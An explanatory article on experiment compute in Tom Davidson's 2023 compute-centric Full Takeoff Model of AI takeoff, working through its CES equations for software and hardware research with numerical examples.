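# Experiment compute in the 2023 compute-centric model of AI takeoff

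## The 2023 takeoff model and the place of compute in it

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) is a computer simulation of how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) might go from economically useful to transformative, a period called "takeoff". Tom Davidson developed it at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and released it with a four-part report in June 2023. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could automate 100%.

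The framework is "compute-centric" because an AI system's capabilities in it depend on how much computation was used to train the system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Trained systems also need computer time to run, and researchers need it to test ideas for better algorithms. A shortage of computer time for these tests could in principle hold back AI research even after AI systems do all the thinking in it. Whether that happens in the FTM depends on a few definitions and one family of formulas.

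The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the model's website, where readers can adjust the parameters in a "playground" and see how the results change. The code is public as *Full Takeoff Model*, with a warning that it is a work in progress. Each uncertain parameter has a best-guess value, a conservative one (slower takeoff) and an aggressive one (faster takeoff).

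### What the model inherits

The starting point was Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, an earlier attempt to forecast when someone could train AI with human-level abilities. Cotra used analogies with brains and evolution, together with trends in machine learning, to estimate how many FLOP the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Better algorithms then count as a discount: they lower the number of operations that a given ability costs. The same thing put the other way round is that each operation becomes worth more, and this gives the quantity on which the FTM runs, effective compute:

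effective compute in the largest training run = algorithm quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithm quality is set to 1 in 2020, one FLOP in 2025 might achieve as much as ten did in 2020. The three factors are multiplied together, so their product grows at the sum of their growth rates.

Cotra had the factors follow smooth curves. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, her best guess was that spending and FLOP per dollar would each double every two and a half years at first, and that algorithms would improve at about the same pace. Davidson made two large changes, which he describes in a post on the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. First, progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much research people pay for. He represents this with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which each doubling of all the research done so far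 produces a certain number of doublings in quality, so each further doubling of quality takes more research than the last. Second, in his model AI systems well short of human level already do part of the work, including part of the research. For this Davidson adapted models of automation from growth economics. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical summary on the website, gives the one by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones as an example.

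The model omits training data as an input, delays before companies use new systems, and the possibility that a new paradigm of AI makes the compute estimates irrelevant. Davidson lists all three omissions as limitations.

### The distance to cross

The end point is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Davidson defines as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and reorganisation would pay for themselves, and that an organisation could finish them within a year if it made them a priority. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020, so "20% of cognitive tasks" means the tasks behind a fifth of those earnings. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few isolated successes such as automated driving could bring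 the share to 5%, and at 50% the transformation might already be under way.

Davidson's median assumption in 2023 was that training AGI would take 1e36 FLOP (a one followed by 36 zeros) using 2020 algorithms. He started from 1e35, Cotra's median for AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, and multiplied it by ten because AGI is a harder target. For comparison, the *Takeoff speeds report* puts the largest public training run as of July 2022 at about 3e24 FLOP. Nobody had measured the compute AGI would require, and Davidson also ran the model with a distribution centred on 1e31, a hundred thousand times lower.

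The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective training compute for AGI and that for AI that can do 20% of the tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% mark at 1e32 FLOP; he considered anything from one to eight orders plausible. The training run for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson's impression from using both was that two more jumps of that size might close the gap, which would make it about five orders. Comparisons of brain size and IQ among humans suggest only about two. As Davidson acknowledges, that figure is probably too low, because the comparison places intelligence on a single scale, while AI systems beat people at some tasks long before they can manage others. The gap also has to fit between current systems and AGI, so a requirement for AGI far below 1e36 FLOP would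 imply a smaller gap too.

Takeoff time is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. Automating tasks requires both AI that can perform them and enough chips to run the copies that would replace everyone doing them. Because the thresholds measure what is possible, AI could reach 100% while most people are still at their jobs.

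Takeoff time is roughly the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would enlarge the biggest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years to cross. The full simulation, which includes help from AI, gives about five years at the best-guess settings.

### Once round the loop

Suppose the largest training run has just reached 1e32 effective FLOP. In the simulation, AI can now perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the general economy. It can probably perform a larger share of those in AI research, because Davidson assumed that research on algorithms and chips is somewhat easier to automate than work in general. If there are enough chips to run it, AI takes over these tasks and people move to the remaining ones.

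Software research, hardware research and economic growth then speed up. Better algorithms make each operation more effective, better chips let each dollar buy more operations, and faster growth leaves more dollars to spend. These are the three factors in the formula for effective compute, so the next training run is larger, the AI it produces can do more tasks, and the calculation repeats. This feedback is small when AI does only a few per cent of the work and grows as that share rises. In the simulations, it shortens the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

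Human money enters the loop through an event that Davidson calls wake-up, the moment when investors and governments recognise what AI could be worth. When he wrote, the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI hardware and software, while he thought that systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions to annual output. So in the model, once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, spending changes gear:

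| Quantity | Growth per year before wake-up | Growth per year after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour in software research | about 20% | 25% |
| Human labour and equipment in hardware research | about 4% | 17% |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | not fixed at one rate | roughly threefold, up to a cap |

After wake-up, the share of compute that goes to AI systems doing research also rises quickly. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes the investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", such as munitions output in the Second World War and the recent revenue of chip makers. The model treats wake-up as a single switch, which simplifies a change that would happen unevenly over years.

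### Three uses of compute

The formula for effective compute describes the compute used for training. Each system is trained once, and in the FTM the size of that training run determines which tasks the system can do.

Runtime compute is the compute a trained system needs to work, and it determines how many copies can run. Davidson assumed that one AGI doing the work of one person would need 1e16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which training AGI takes 1e32 FLOP, less than the usual assumption, and lasts four months, or about ten million seconds. The chips must therefore deliver 1e25 FLOP per second, and after training a tenth of them can run 100 million AGIs to do research. The same calculation with 1e36 FLOP and all of the chips gives ten trillion AGIs, the figure in Davidson's summary. He estimated that tens of thousands of people were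 then working on software for the most advanced AI. Because the AGIs would far outnumber them, runtime compute seldom limits progress in the simulations.

The two uses can also replace each other to some extent. A weaker system that is given more time to think, or that generates a hundred answers and picks the best, can match a stronger one. Davidson guessed that this tradeoff might shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude.

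Someone who thinks of a better way to train a model has to test it, usually by training smaller models with and without the change, and that takes chips no matter who had the idea. The FTM measures this experiment compute in physical terms, without adjusting for better algorithms. Software progress can therefore multiply AI researchers very quickly without increasing experiment compute, which grows only when somebody adds chips or improves them. For example, if algorithms become twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but experiment compute stays the same.

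Davidson's documents are not quite consistent about whether the simulation accounts for experiment compute. In a footnote to the full report, he writes that it omits bottlenecks from computational experiments, but in his June 2023 summary he includes physical compute for experiments as an input to software research. The full report presents mid-2022 figures as current, so the footnote probably describes an earlier version of the simulation.

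### Cooks, ovens and the CES function

To say how much a hundred million researchers achieve with a fixed stock of chips, one needs a rule for combining unlike inputs. The FTM uses the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a standard tool in economics. A bakery shows how it works. Let C be the number of cooks and O the number of ovens, each measured relative to today, and let *a* be the weight on cooks. Then output, also relative to today, is

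output = [*a* × C^rho + (1 − *a*) × O^rho]^(1/rho)

The substitution parameter, rho, sets how well one input can stand in for the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is 1/(1 − rho). At rho = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes and the formula is a weighted sum, so an extra cook adds the same amount of bread however few ovens there are. As rho falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches fixed proportions, where each cook needs an oven and any surplus cook stands idle. The Cobb-Douglas case lies between these, at rho = 0. The formula is undefined there because it would divide by zero, but as rho approaches zero it approaches C^*a* × O^(1 − *a*). With equal weights and the number of ovens fixed, every doubling of cooks raises output by about 41%, however many cooks there already are.

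The table keeps the ovens fixed, gives both inputs equal weight and adds cooks.

| rho | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the cooks | With 100 times | With unlimited cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| towards minus infinity (fixed proportions) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

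When rho is below zero, output has a ceiling. As C grows, the term for cooks, C^rho, shrinks towards zero, and output approaches (1 − *a*)^(1/rho), which here is 0.5^(−2), or 4. The ceiling depends on the weight given to ovens as well as on rho. If that weight were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at the same rho would be 100, and a bakery with ten times the cooks would be far below it.

Davidson applies the same function to tasks. Suppose AI automates half of them. People move to the other half, which doubles the number working on each task. If AI only matches that increase on its own tasks, output doubles. With unlimited AI on the automated half, output rises by a further factor that depends on rho. Davidson's best guess for rho was −0.5, based on evidence he considered only weakly relevant. That value makes the further factor 4, as in the bakery, so output is eight times the original. By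 the same reasoning, automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64.

The FTM has three production functions of this type, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In the first two, machinery and equipment perform a fixed fraction of the tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGIs with no additional machinery would raise world output only about sixfold. In software research, experiment compute takes the place of machinery.

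## How the model combines researchers, AI workers and experiment compute

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the same inputs for all three production functions in the FTM: capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity factor. In software research, experiment compute takes the place of capital, so at each time step the simulation combines the work of human researchers, the work of AI researchers and the experiments.

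The model combines researchers, AI workers and experiment compute in two layers. The inner layer combines human and AI work into a single quantity, cognitive input. The outer layer combines cognitive input with experiment compute to give research input, the amount of software research the world does in a year.

### The equation

Davidson's summary describes the layers in words. In symbols, with each amount measured relative to a starting year, they come to

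R = [(1 − s) × C^rho_E + s × E^rho_E]^(1/rho_E)

C = [average over all cognitive tasks of T^rho_T]^(1/rho_T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | research input |
| C | cognitive input |
| E | experiment compute, in physical terms |
| s | weight on experiments |
| rho_E | substitution parameter between thinking and experiments |
| T | work on one cognitive task, by people and AI systems together |
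| rho_T | substitution parameter between one cognitive task and another |

R, C, E and every T equal 1 at the start. This basic form omits the general productivity factor and the parallelisation penalty, an exponent that makes doubling simultaneous effort yield less than double the progress.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the outer layer is still a proposal. Davidson suggests that physical compute could "perform some fraction" of the tasks in software research, and he believed that Epoch was investigating such a model. Experiments would then be one more group of tasks, which only chips can do. This is equivalent to the two-layer formula if rho_E and rho_T are equal, because the outer exponent then cancels the inner one, leaving a single bracket. If the two values differ, thinking can replace experiments more or less easily than work on one cognitive task replaces work on another.

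The outer layer has the same form as a standard formula for an economy with two inputs. Forethought's later article *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from the version of this formula with physical capital and labour, and uses it to state precisely the argument that a shortage of compute would hold back automated research.

### How much partial automation adds

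Suppose AI can perform a share x of the cognitive tasks in software research, and the number of human researchers stays the same. The researchers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work as before.

AI has to match that on its own tasks, because the model counts a task as automated only when AI can do more of it than people were doing. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of email. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated the task once it can write more than a billion a day of similar quality. A little beyond that point, it makes economic sense for the people to do something else. If they take up coding, there is more human coding than before, so AI needs more runtime compute to automate coding as well.

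Every task therefore gets at least 1/(1 − x) times the original amount of work, and cognitive input rises by at least the same factor:

minimum C = 1/(1 − x)

To find the maximum, let the amount of AI work grow without limit. Because rho_T is negative, T^rho_T falls to zero for the automated tasks, and only the tasks that people still do contribute to the average. They make up a share 1 − x of the total, and each has T = 1/(1 − x), so

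maximum C = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^rho_T]^(1/rho_T) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−rho_T))

Davidson's best guess for rho_T is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum. The table also includes a case between these two limits, in which AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs.

| Share of tasks automated | C if AI only matches people on each task | C if AI does 10 times as much on each task | C with unlimited AI |
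|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 | 1.95 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 17 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 | 1,000 |

When AI can do only a fifth of the tasks, adding more AI systems makes little difference, because a tenfold advantage already takes C to 1.7 out of a possible 1.95. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, a tenfold advantage still leaves C far below its maximum, and more runtime compute would keep helping for a long time. Once AI does all the tasks, cognitive input is proportional to the amount of AI work and has no maximum of its own.

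Changing rho_T has no effect on the minimum but a large effect on the maximum. For half the tasks, the maximum would be 4 if rho_T were −1 and 32 if it were −0.25. Because the value used, −0.5, is only a guess, the maximum is much less certain than the minimum.

All these figures describe the immediate effect. If AI automated half of the research tasks overnight, the year's research would at least double, before accounting for any limit from experiments, but the rate of progress would fall again as researchers used up the easier ideas. More human researchers would multiply the effect. In Davidson's example for hardware research, growing human investment doubles the inputs and AI automation doubles them again, so the total rises fourfold.

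### How the automated share rises

The size of the largest training run determines x. The simulation calculates the training requirement for every share of tasks from the effective FLOP gap. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, each extra order of magnitude of training unlocks more tasks than the one before, and going from about 1% of tasks to 20% takes half as many orders of magnitude as going from 20% to 100%. At the best-guess settings, where 20% of tasks in the general economy need 1e32 FLOP and all of them need 1e36, AI would therefore reach about 1% at 1e30.

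This shape differs from Davidson's own best guess, which was that the stretch from 1% to 20% is about as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100%, or wider. Using that guess would have ruled out many of the scenarios he wanted to examine. For example, if AGI needs 1e30 FLOP and the gap from 20% to 100% is four orders of magnitude, the 20% mark is at 1e26. If the lower stretch were just as wide, 1% of tasks would need only 1e22 FLOP, far less than the 3e24 used in the largest training run at the time. AI should then already have been worth well over $500 billion a year, but estimates of its actual revenue were between $10 billion and $100 billion.

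The share of tasks automated, x, is higher in AI research than in the whole economy. Davidson suggests that when AI can automate 20% of tasks in general, it might already have automated 40% of those in research. At that point, the table gives a factor of 1.7 to 4.6 for cognitive input in research, while the same formula gives 1.25 to 1.95 for the economy.

### What one AI worker contributes

An AI system can contribute to research in the simulation without being able to do all of a researcher's work. The simulation has dozens of tasks, each with its own training and runtime compute requirements. The *Takeoff speeds report* says the most natural reading is that different AI systems perform different tasks. A small model might perform one task with a fraction of the compute that another task needs. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting project, mentions that Epoch's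 subsequent model, GATE, also divided software and hardware research into many tasks.

To turn runtime compute into work, the simulation also needs to know how productive an AI worker is. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* lists the advantages that Davidson allowed for:

| Advantage over a human worker | Gain in research | Gain in producing goods |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | 10 times | not counted |
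| No sleep or leisure | 3 times | 3 times |
| Better motivation | 2 times | 2 times |
| Total | 60 times | 6 times |

The tenfold gain from speed compares one fast worker with many slower ones doing the same total amount of work. Two of Davidson's advisers, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, thought that AI could run a thousand times faster than a person. One system would then do as much work in a year as a thousand people. The single system would duplicate less work and could build on earlier results, and Davidson estimated this advantage at about a factor of ten.

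He also considered a hundredfold gain because every copy could be as productive as the best human worker. He left it out for research because most researchers are already near the top of the range, and he doubted that it would hold for ordinary jobs because AI systems would lack the context. The appendix applies these gains to a starting figure of 1e17 FLOP per second for one AGI. Dividing that by six gives 1.7e16, which is close to the 1e16 in Davidson's summary and may be its source. The corresponding figure for research is 1.7e15.

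None of the gains is based on measurement, but an error in them has a limited effect in the inner layer as long as people still do a good part of the work. If half the tasks are automated, making AI workers ten times as productive raises C from 2 to 4.6 at most, and another factor of ten raises it only to 6.6.

### Adding the experiments

The outer layer's two settings are the weight on experiments, s, and the substitution parameter, rho_E. Davidson gives no numbers for them in the main text of his summary, but writes that a limited amount of physical compute "has the potential to bottleneck software progress". The examples that follow use s = 0.3 for illustration, which is not the model's default value.

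One way to choose the weight is from what AI companies spend. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the last dollar spent on staff does as much good as the last dollar spent on experiments. In a CES function, each input's initial share of spending then equals its weight. A laboratory that spent $70 million on researchers and $30 million on experiments would give s = 0.3. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests this method in a footnote, but points out that AI companies use chips to develop and run their products as well as to improve their algorithms, so their total spending on compute would overstate the importance of experiments.

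Experiments' share of the total changes as research becomes automated. Suppose cognitive input rises tenfold, experiment compute stays the same and rho_E is −0.5. The term for cognitive input falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 10^(−0.5), or 0.22, while the term for experiments stays at 0.3. Experiments now account for 58% of the total, up from 30%. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the scarce input gains a larger share of the value as the other becomes abundant. A company would then want to spend a larger part of its money on experiments, although s stays at 0.3 in the formula.

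Davidson had no direct measurement of rho_E. In the other two production functions, he assumed that a shortage of equipment holds back research much less than it holds back the economy. He guessed that unlimited AGIs with no extra capital would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but increase world output only sixfold. He calls these wild guesses. The intuition is that billions of copies of the cleverest people, running at a hundred times normal speed, could speed up research a great deal but would find it much harder to supply everyone with more goods without better technology. It seems reasonable to expect software research to resemble hardware research in this respect, but this is a judgement about what very clever researchers could do with few experiments, which nobody has been able to observe.

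Now suppose cognitive input doubles while experiment compute stays the same. With rho_E = −0.5,

R = [0.7 × 2^(−0.5) + 0.3]^(−2) = 0.795^(−2) = 1.58

In the Cobb-Douglas case, where rho_E is zero,

R = 2^0.7 = 1.62

The two results differ by less than 3%. Even at rho_E = −1, research input would rise to 1.54 times its original level, compared with 1.7 times if the inputs were perfect substitutes. Whatever rho_E is, a small percentage increase in C raises R by about 0.7 times that percentage, because the weights alone determine the effect of a small increase. rho_E determines how quickly the benefit of further increases fades.

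This makes rho_E hard to estimate from ordinary experience. A company that doubled its number of researchers and bought no new chips would have to measure its research output to within a couple of per cent to tell −0.5 from zero, and research output is hard to measure at all. Larger changes make the difference easier to see. If cognitive input rises tenfold with experiment compute fixed, research input rises 3.7 times at −0.5 and 5 times at zero. As cognitive input keeps growing, research input approaches a ceiling at −0.5 but keeps rising without limit at zero.

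Combining the layers considerably reduces the effect of automation. The table shows the case where AI has automated half of the cognitive tasks and experiment compute has not changed.

| Amount of AI work on each automated task | Cognitive input | Research input, rho_E = −0.5 | Research input, rho_E = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people on their tasks | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 times as much | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
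| Unlimited | 8 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The range of 2 to 8 for cognitive input shrinks to between 1.6 and 3.3 for research input, or 4.3 at most in the Cobb-Douglas case. Human investment and automation together also raise research input by less than they raise cognitive input. If they raise cognitive input fourfold, research input rises about 2.4 times at rho_E = −0.5 unless experiment compute grows too. If cognitive input and experiment compute both rise fourfold, so does research input.

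### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The model measures E in physical terms, which is a substantial assumption. If a new training method needs half the computation, testing the next method should need less computation too.

The *Takeoff speeds report* takes this possibility seriously. It considers software that becomes more efficient while the AI systems stay equally capable, and it assumes that the cost of an experiment is proportional to the cost of running the system under study. Each doubling of efficiency then halves the physical compute per experiment. What happens to the total depends on how many more experiments the next doubling requires:

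| Experiments for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before | Physical compute for each doubling |
|---|---|
| The same number | falls by half every time |
| Twice as many | stays the same |
| Three times as many | rises by half every time |

In the last case, ten doublings would multiply the compute needed by nearly 58. Davidson thought the number of experiments needed was unlikely to grow fast enough to stop improvements in efficiency. The sceptic in Forethought's article disagrees, arguing that with compute held constant, progress slows even if researchers have made each experiment as efficient as they can, because they pick the easy ideas first and need more and more experiments to find the next ones.

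The argument changes when AI systems also become more capable. A better system may use more computation, and researchers improving it must test on something comparable, so physical compute per experiment may fall more slowly or even increase. Davidson thought experiments would probably hold back capability gains eventually, though perhaps only after several orders of magnitude of improvement. Until then, researchers could test ideas on smaller models, reason more from first principles, guess the result of a training run from its first hundred steps, or go back to writing more of the software by hand.

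Counting only physical compute means assuming that these effects cancel, so that an experiment needs the same amount of compute however good the algorithms become. This is a cautious assumption for estimating whether AI could speed up its own development. If AI does all the cognitive tasks and algorithms become twice as good, C doubles. With physical compute fixed and s = 0.3, research input rises by a factor of 1.58 at rho_E = −0.5. If each experiment also needed half as much compute, twice as many could be run, and research input would double.

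Algorithmic progress may also depend on physical compute because, as Christiano suggested, much of it consists of adapting software to larger machines. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, two algorithms have efficiencies of 100 and 105 on a computer that performs 1e9 FLOP per second. On a computer ten times as fast, the first has an efficiency of 110 and the second 200. Without the faster computer, most of the second algorithm's advantage would have been invisible and of little use. If progress is usually like this, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of improvements sooner than the historical record suggests.

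Christiano and Shulman commissioned a test of two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021, each running at the older and the newer scale of computing. The result was ambiguous. Stockfish's lead in Elo, the usual rating for chess players, was about 1,000 points at the old scale and 800 at the new one, so the newer program did not seem to depend on newer hardware. But Stockfish could match Fritz with 100 times less computation at the old scale and about 500 times less at the new one, which suggests that it did depend on newer hardware. Davidson concluded that software progress plausibly depends on larger hardware to some extent. The two-layer equation has no separate term for this, although a larger weight on experiments would have a similar effect.

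### Dividing the world's chips

Training, AI workers and experiments all draw on the same chips. The simulation keeps a running total of the world's computing capacity and adds each year's production to it, as the *Takeoff speeds report* describes:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity + world output × fraction of output spent on chips × FLOP per dollar

The sum doesn't subtract chips that wear out. Davidson assumes that worldwide spending on chips grows by about 22% a year after wake-up. Growth in world output accounts for about 3 percentage points of that at first, and the rest comes from spending a larger fraction of output on chips.

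The largest training run uses a fraction of this capacity. When Davidson wrote, he estimated that this fraction could grow by three to four orders of magnitude, and he expected that by 2030 it would have room to grow by only one or two. After wake-up, threefold yearly growth brings the largest run to about 10% of the world's computing capacity within a few years, even without help from AI. Spending on it can keep rising to about 1% of world output, though AGI arrives before that in most simulations.

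The share of global compute that runs AIs doing software research also rises quickly after wake-up and stops at about 20%. Hardware research has its own growing share, and the rest goes to AI systems that produce goods and services. The 20% limit applies to running AI workers, so it doesn't include compute for experiments.

Even with a limit of 20%, the chips in Davidson's example of ten trillion AGIs could run two trillion AI researchers. Long before then, raising the share from 1% to 20% would give twenty times as many AI workers without any new chips. If half of the tasks were automated and AI only just matched people before the change, cognitive input would rise from 2 to 5.3. Research input would rise from 1.6 to 2.8 if experiment compute stayed the same and rho_E were −0.5.

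This source of growth ends when the share reaches its cap. After that, the number of AI workers can grow only through more chips, better chips or better algorithms, and only better algorithms leave experiment compute unchanged. Suppose physical capacity and algorithm quality both double in a year, while every share of compute stays constant and AI already does all the cognitive tasks. The number of AI workers then quadruples and experiment compute doubles. If experiments have a weight of 0.3, research input rises by a factor of 3.2, whether rho_E is −0.5 or zero.

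The running total probably overstates how much compute is available for experiments. It includes every kind of chip and assumes that they all run continuously. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that the model's failure to distinguish AI chips from other chips is a weakness. For example, the total includes the processors in phones and laptops, which an AI company could not easily use to test a new way of training a large model.

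## How the model represents hardware research

In the FTM, experiment compute grows only when the world makes more chips or better chips, and better chips come from hardware research. The equation for hardware research has the same form as the one for software research, but here the input that neither people nor AI can replace is physical capital, which means the laboratories, machines and instruments used to test how a material behaves or whether a new chip design works.

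### The equation

With every amount measured relative to a starting year, and without the parallelisation penalty, research input for hardware is

R_H = [(1 − s_H) × C_H^rho_H + s_H × K^rho_H]^(1/rho_H)

C_H is the combined work of human researchers and AI systems, K is physical capital, s_H is the weight on capital, and rho_H sets how well thinking can replace equipment.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives capital a weight of 0.3, based on a breakdown of research costs in which labour takes at least 65% and perhaps as much as 90%, depending on how one classifies certain subcategories. That leaves 10% to 35% for capital, so 0.3 is near the top of the range. But the figures cover all kinds of research, and chip research may need more equipment than most. The model also treats everything researchers do as cognitive work. The manual part of running an experiment, which software alone cannot do,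 belongs with the equipment, and counting it there would justify a larger weight.

The report explains the effect of automation using the simpler Cobb-Douglas case, where rho_H is zero, although the simulation uses the full CES form. If AI does a fraction f of the cognitive tasks, it adds 0.7 × f × (growth of effective compute) to the growth of research input. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and f is a quarter, AI adds 17.5%, just above the 17% expected from human investment after wake-up. So until AI can do about a quarter of the tasks, extra people and money add more to this growth than automation does. A negative rho_H would raise this threshold somewhat.

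The simulation starts with 16 million hardware researchers, which is 10 to 100 times too many by the report's own account. The error makes little difference, because runtime compute seldom delays automation.

### Where the ceilings of 100 and 6 come from

Davidson's guesses for unlimited AGIs with no extra capital, about 100 times for hardware research and six times for world output, fix the substitution parameters. As with the bakery's ovens, the ceiling depends only on the weight and rho:

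ceiling = s_H^(1/rho_H)

A weight of 0.3 and a ceiling of 100 require a rho_H of about −0.26, or an elasticity of substitution of 0.79. For world output, the report gives capital a weight of 0.5, roughly its share of global income. With that weight, a ceiling of 6 requires a rho of about −0.39. The report mentions a ceiling of about 4, which corresponds to a rho of −0.5 at the same weight, so the guessed ceiling apparently changed between drafts.

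Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.3 while keeping rho at −0.39 would raise the ceiling from 6 to about 22. The change in rho, which makes substitution easier, accounts for the rest of the increase to 100.

The guess of 100 for the hardware ceiling depends heavily on rho_H and the capital weight. If rho_H stays at −0.26, the ceiling is 55 with a capital weight of 0.35 and about 6,700 with a weight of 0.1, and both weights are within the range of the cost data. If the weight stays at 0.3, the ceiling is 11 at a rho_H of −0.5 and about 400 at −0.2. The figure of 100 is therefore best read as meaning that the ceiling is high but finite.

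Hardware research is also far from its ceiling. The table uses the rho values calculated above and holds capital fixed.

| Increase in cognitive input | Hardware research input | World output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 13 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 times | 29 | 5.0 |
| 1 million times | 79 | 5.9 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 6 |

Extra AI workers remain useful for longer in hardware research than in the economy as a whole. A thousandfold increase in thinking takes hardware research less than a third of the way to its limit, but takes world output most of the way. This is why the *Takeoff speeds report* says that going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise world output by much less than a factor of two.

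If laboratories double their equipment, the limit on hardware research doubles too. In the simulation, capital for hardware research grows at about 17% a year after wake-up, and a little faster once AI has sped up the economy.

### From research to calculation per dollar

Hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, the amount of calculation that a dollar buys. To estimate how many times this doubles with each doubling of all past research, the report compares the growth of real spending on semiconductor research with the growth of FLOP per dollar:

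| Period | Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Both periods together | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| Graphics processors only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

These are continuous growth rates, so 17% compounds to about 18.5% over a year. The model uses the figure for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which companies train most AI systems. The returns to hardware research, about five doublings per doubling of research, are four times those assumed for software, where each doubling of research produces 1.25 doublings of algorithm quality.

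The number starts at five, falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold improvement, and reaches zero at the physical limits of computing. According to the report, this decline barely changes the results as long as the limit is at least 1e25 FLOP per dollar.

The estimate also depends on what counts as hardware research. The model counts research spending across the whole semiconductor industry, which was about $80 billion in 2022. Spending on AI chip design alone was much smaller and probably grew faster, so the model may underestimate progress in the next few years. Over decades, progress in chips also depends on materials science and electronics in general, where annual spending is several times larger and harder to increase quickly. The model may therefore overestimate progress in the long run.

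The forecast that spending will grow 17% a year after wake-up is based on loose comparisons. American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Among chip companies, Nvidia's research budget grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. The budget of ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, grew 17% a year, while that of the manufacturer TSMC grew only 4% to 5%. Davidson would have been surprised by growth under 8% or over 35%.

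Cumulative research spending responds slowly when annual spending starts to grow faster. After annual spending has grown at 5% for a long time, the total equals twenty years of spending at the current rate, so a few years of faster growth add little to it. If the total also grew at 17%, FLOP per dollar would double in less than ten months. The table shows the effect of raising annual spending growth from 5% to 17%, assuming that each doubling of cumulative spending always doubles FLOP per dollar five times and that AI doesn't help with the research.

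| Years after the switch | Annual spending | Growth of cumulative spending | Time for FLOP per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8.4% | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 5.5 | 11.8% | 1.2 years |
| 15 | 12.8 | 14.3% | 1.0 years |

By the last row, research would cost about a trillion dollars a year, or roughly 1% of world output. Davidson's summary gives 1% as the model's cap, but the full report gives 3%.

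A sudden jump in research would have a much quicker effect. If annual spending doubled overnight, cumulative spending would grow at 10% instead of 5%. Davidson thought such a jump plausible but doubted that the industry could use so much money well, and the model leaves it out. But AI can have the same effect in the simulation, because automation multiplies research input even before budgets grow. At the ceiling of 100, laboratories would do twenty years' worth of research in about ten weeks. If returns were still five doublings, FLOP per dollar would rise 32-fold in that time.

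### From a new design to the chips in use

A better chip has to be manufactured before it can be used, sometimes with new equipment or in a new factory, whereas a better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as it is written. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives estimates of construction time ranging from two to five years. The model therefore includes an optional delay between designing a chip and starting production.

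Such a delay matters more when research is faster. If FLOP per dollar doubles every three years, factories a year behind the laboratories make chips with about 20% less FLOP per dollar than the newest design. If it doubles every three months, their chips have one-sixteenth the FLOP per dollar of the newest design.

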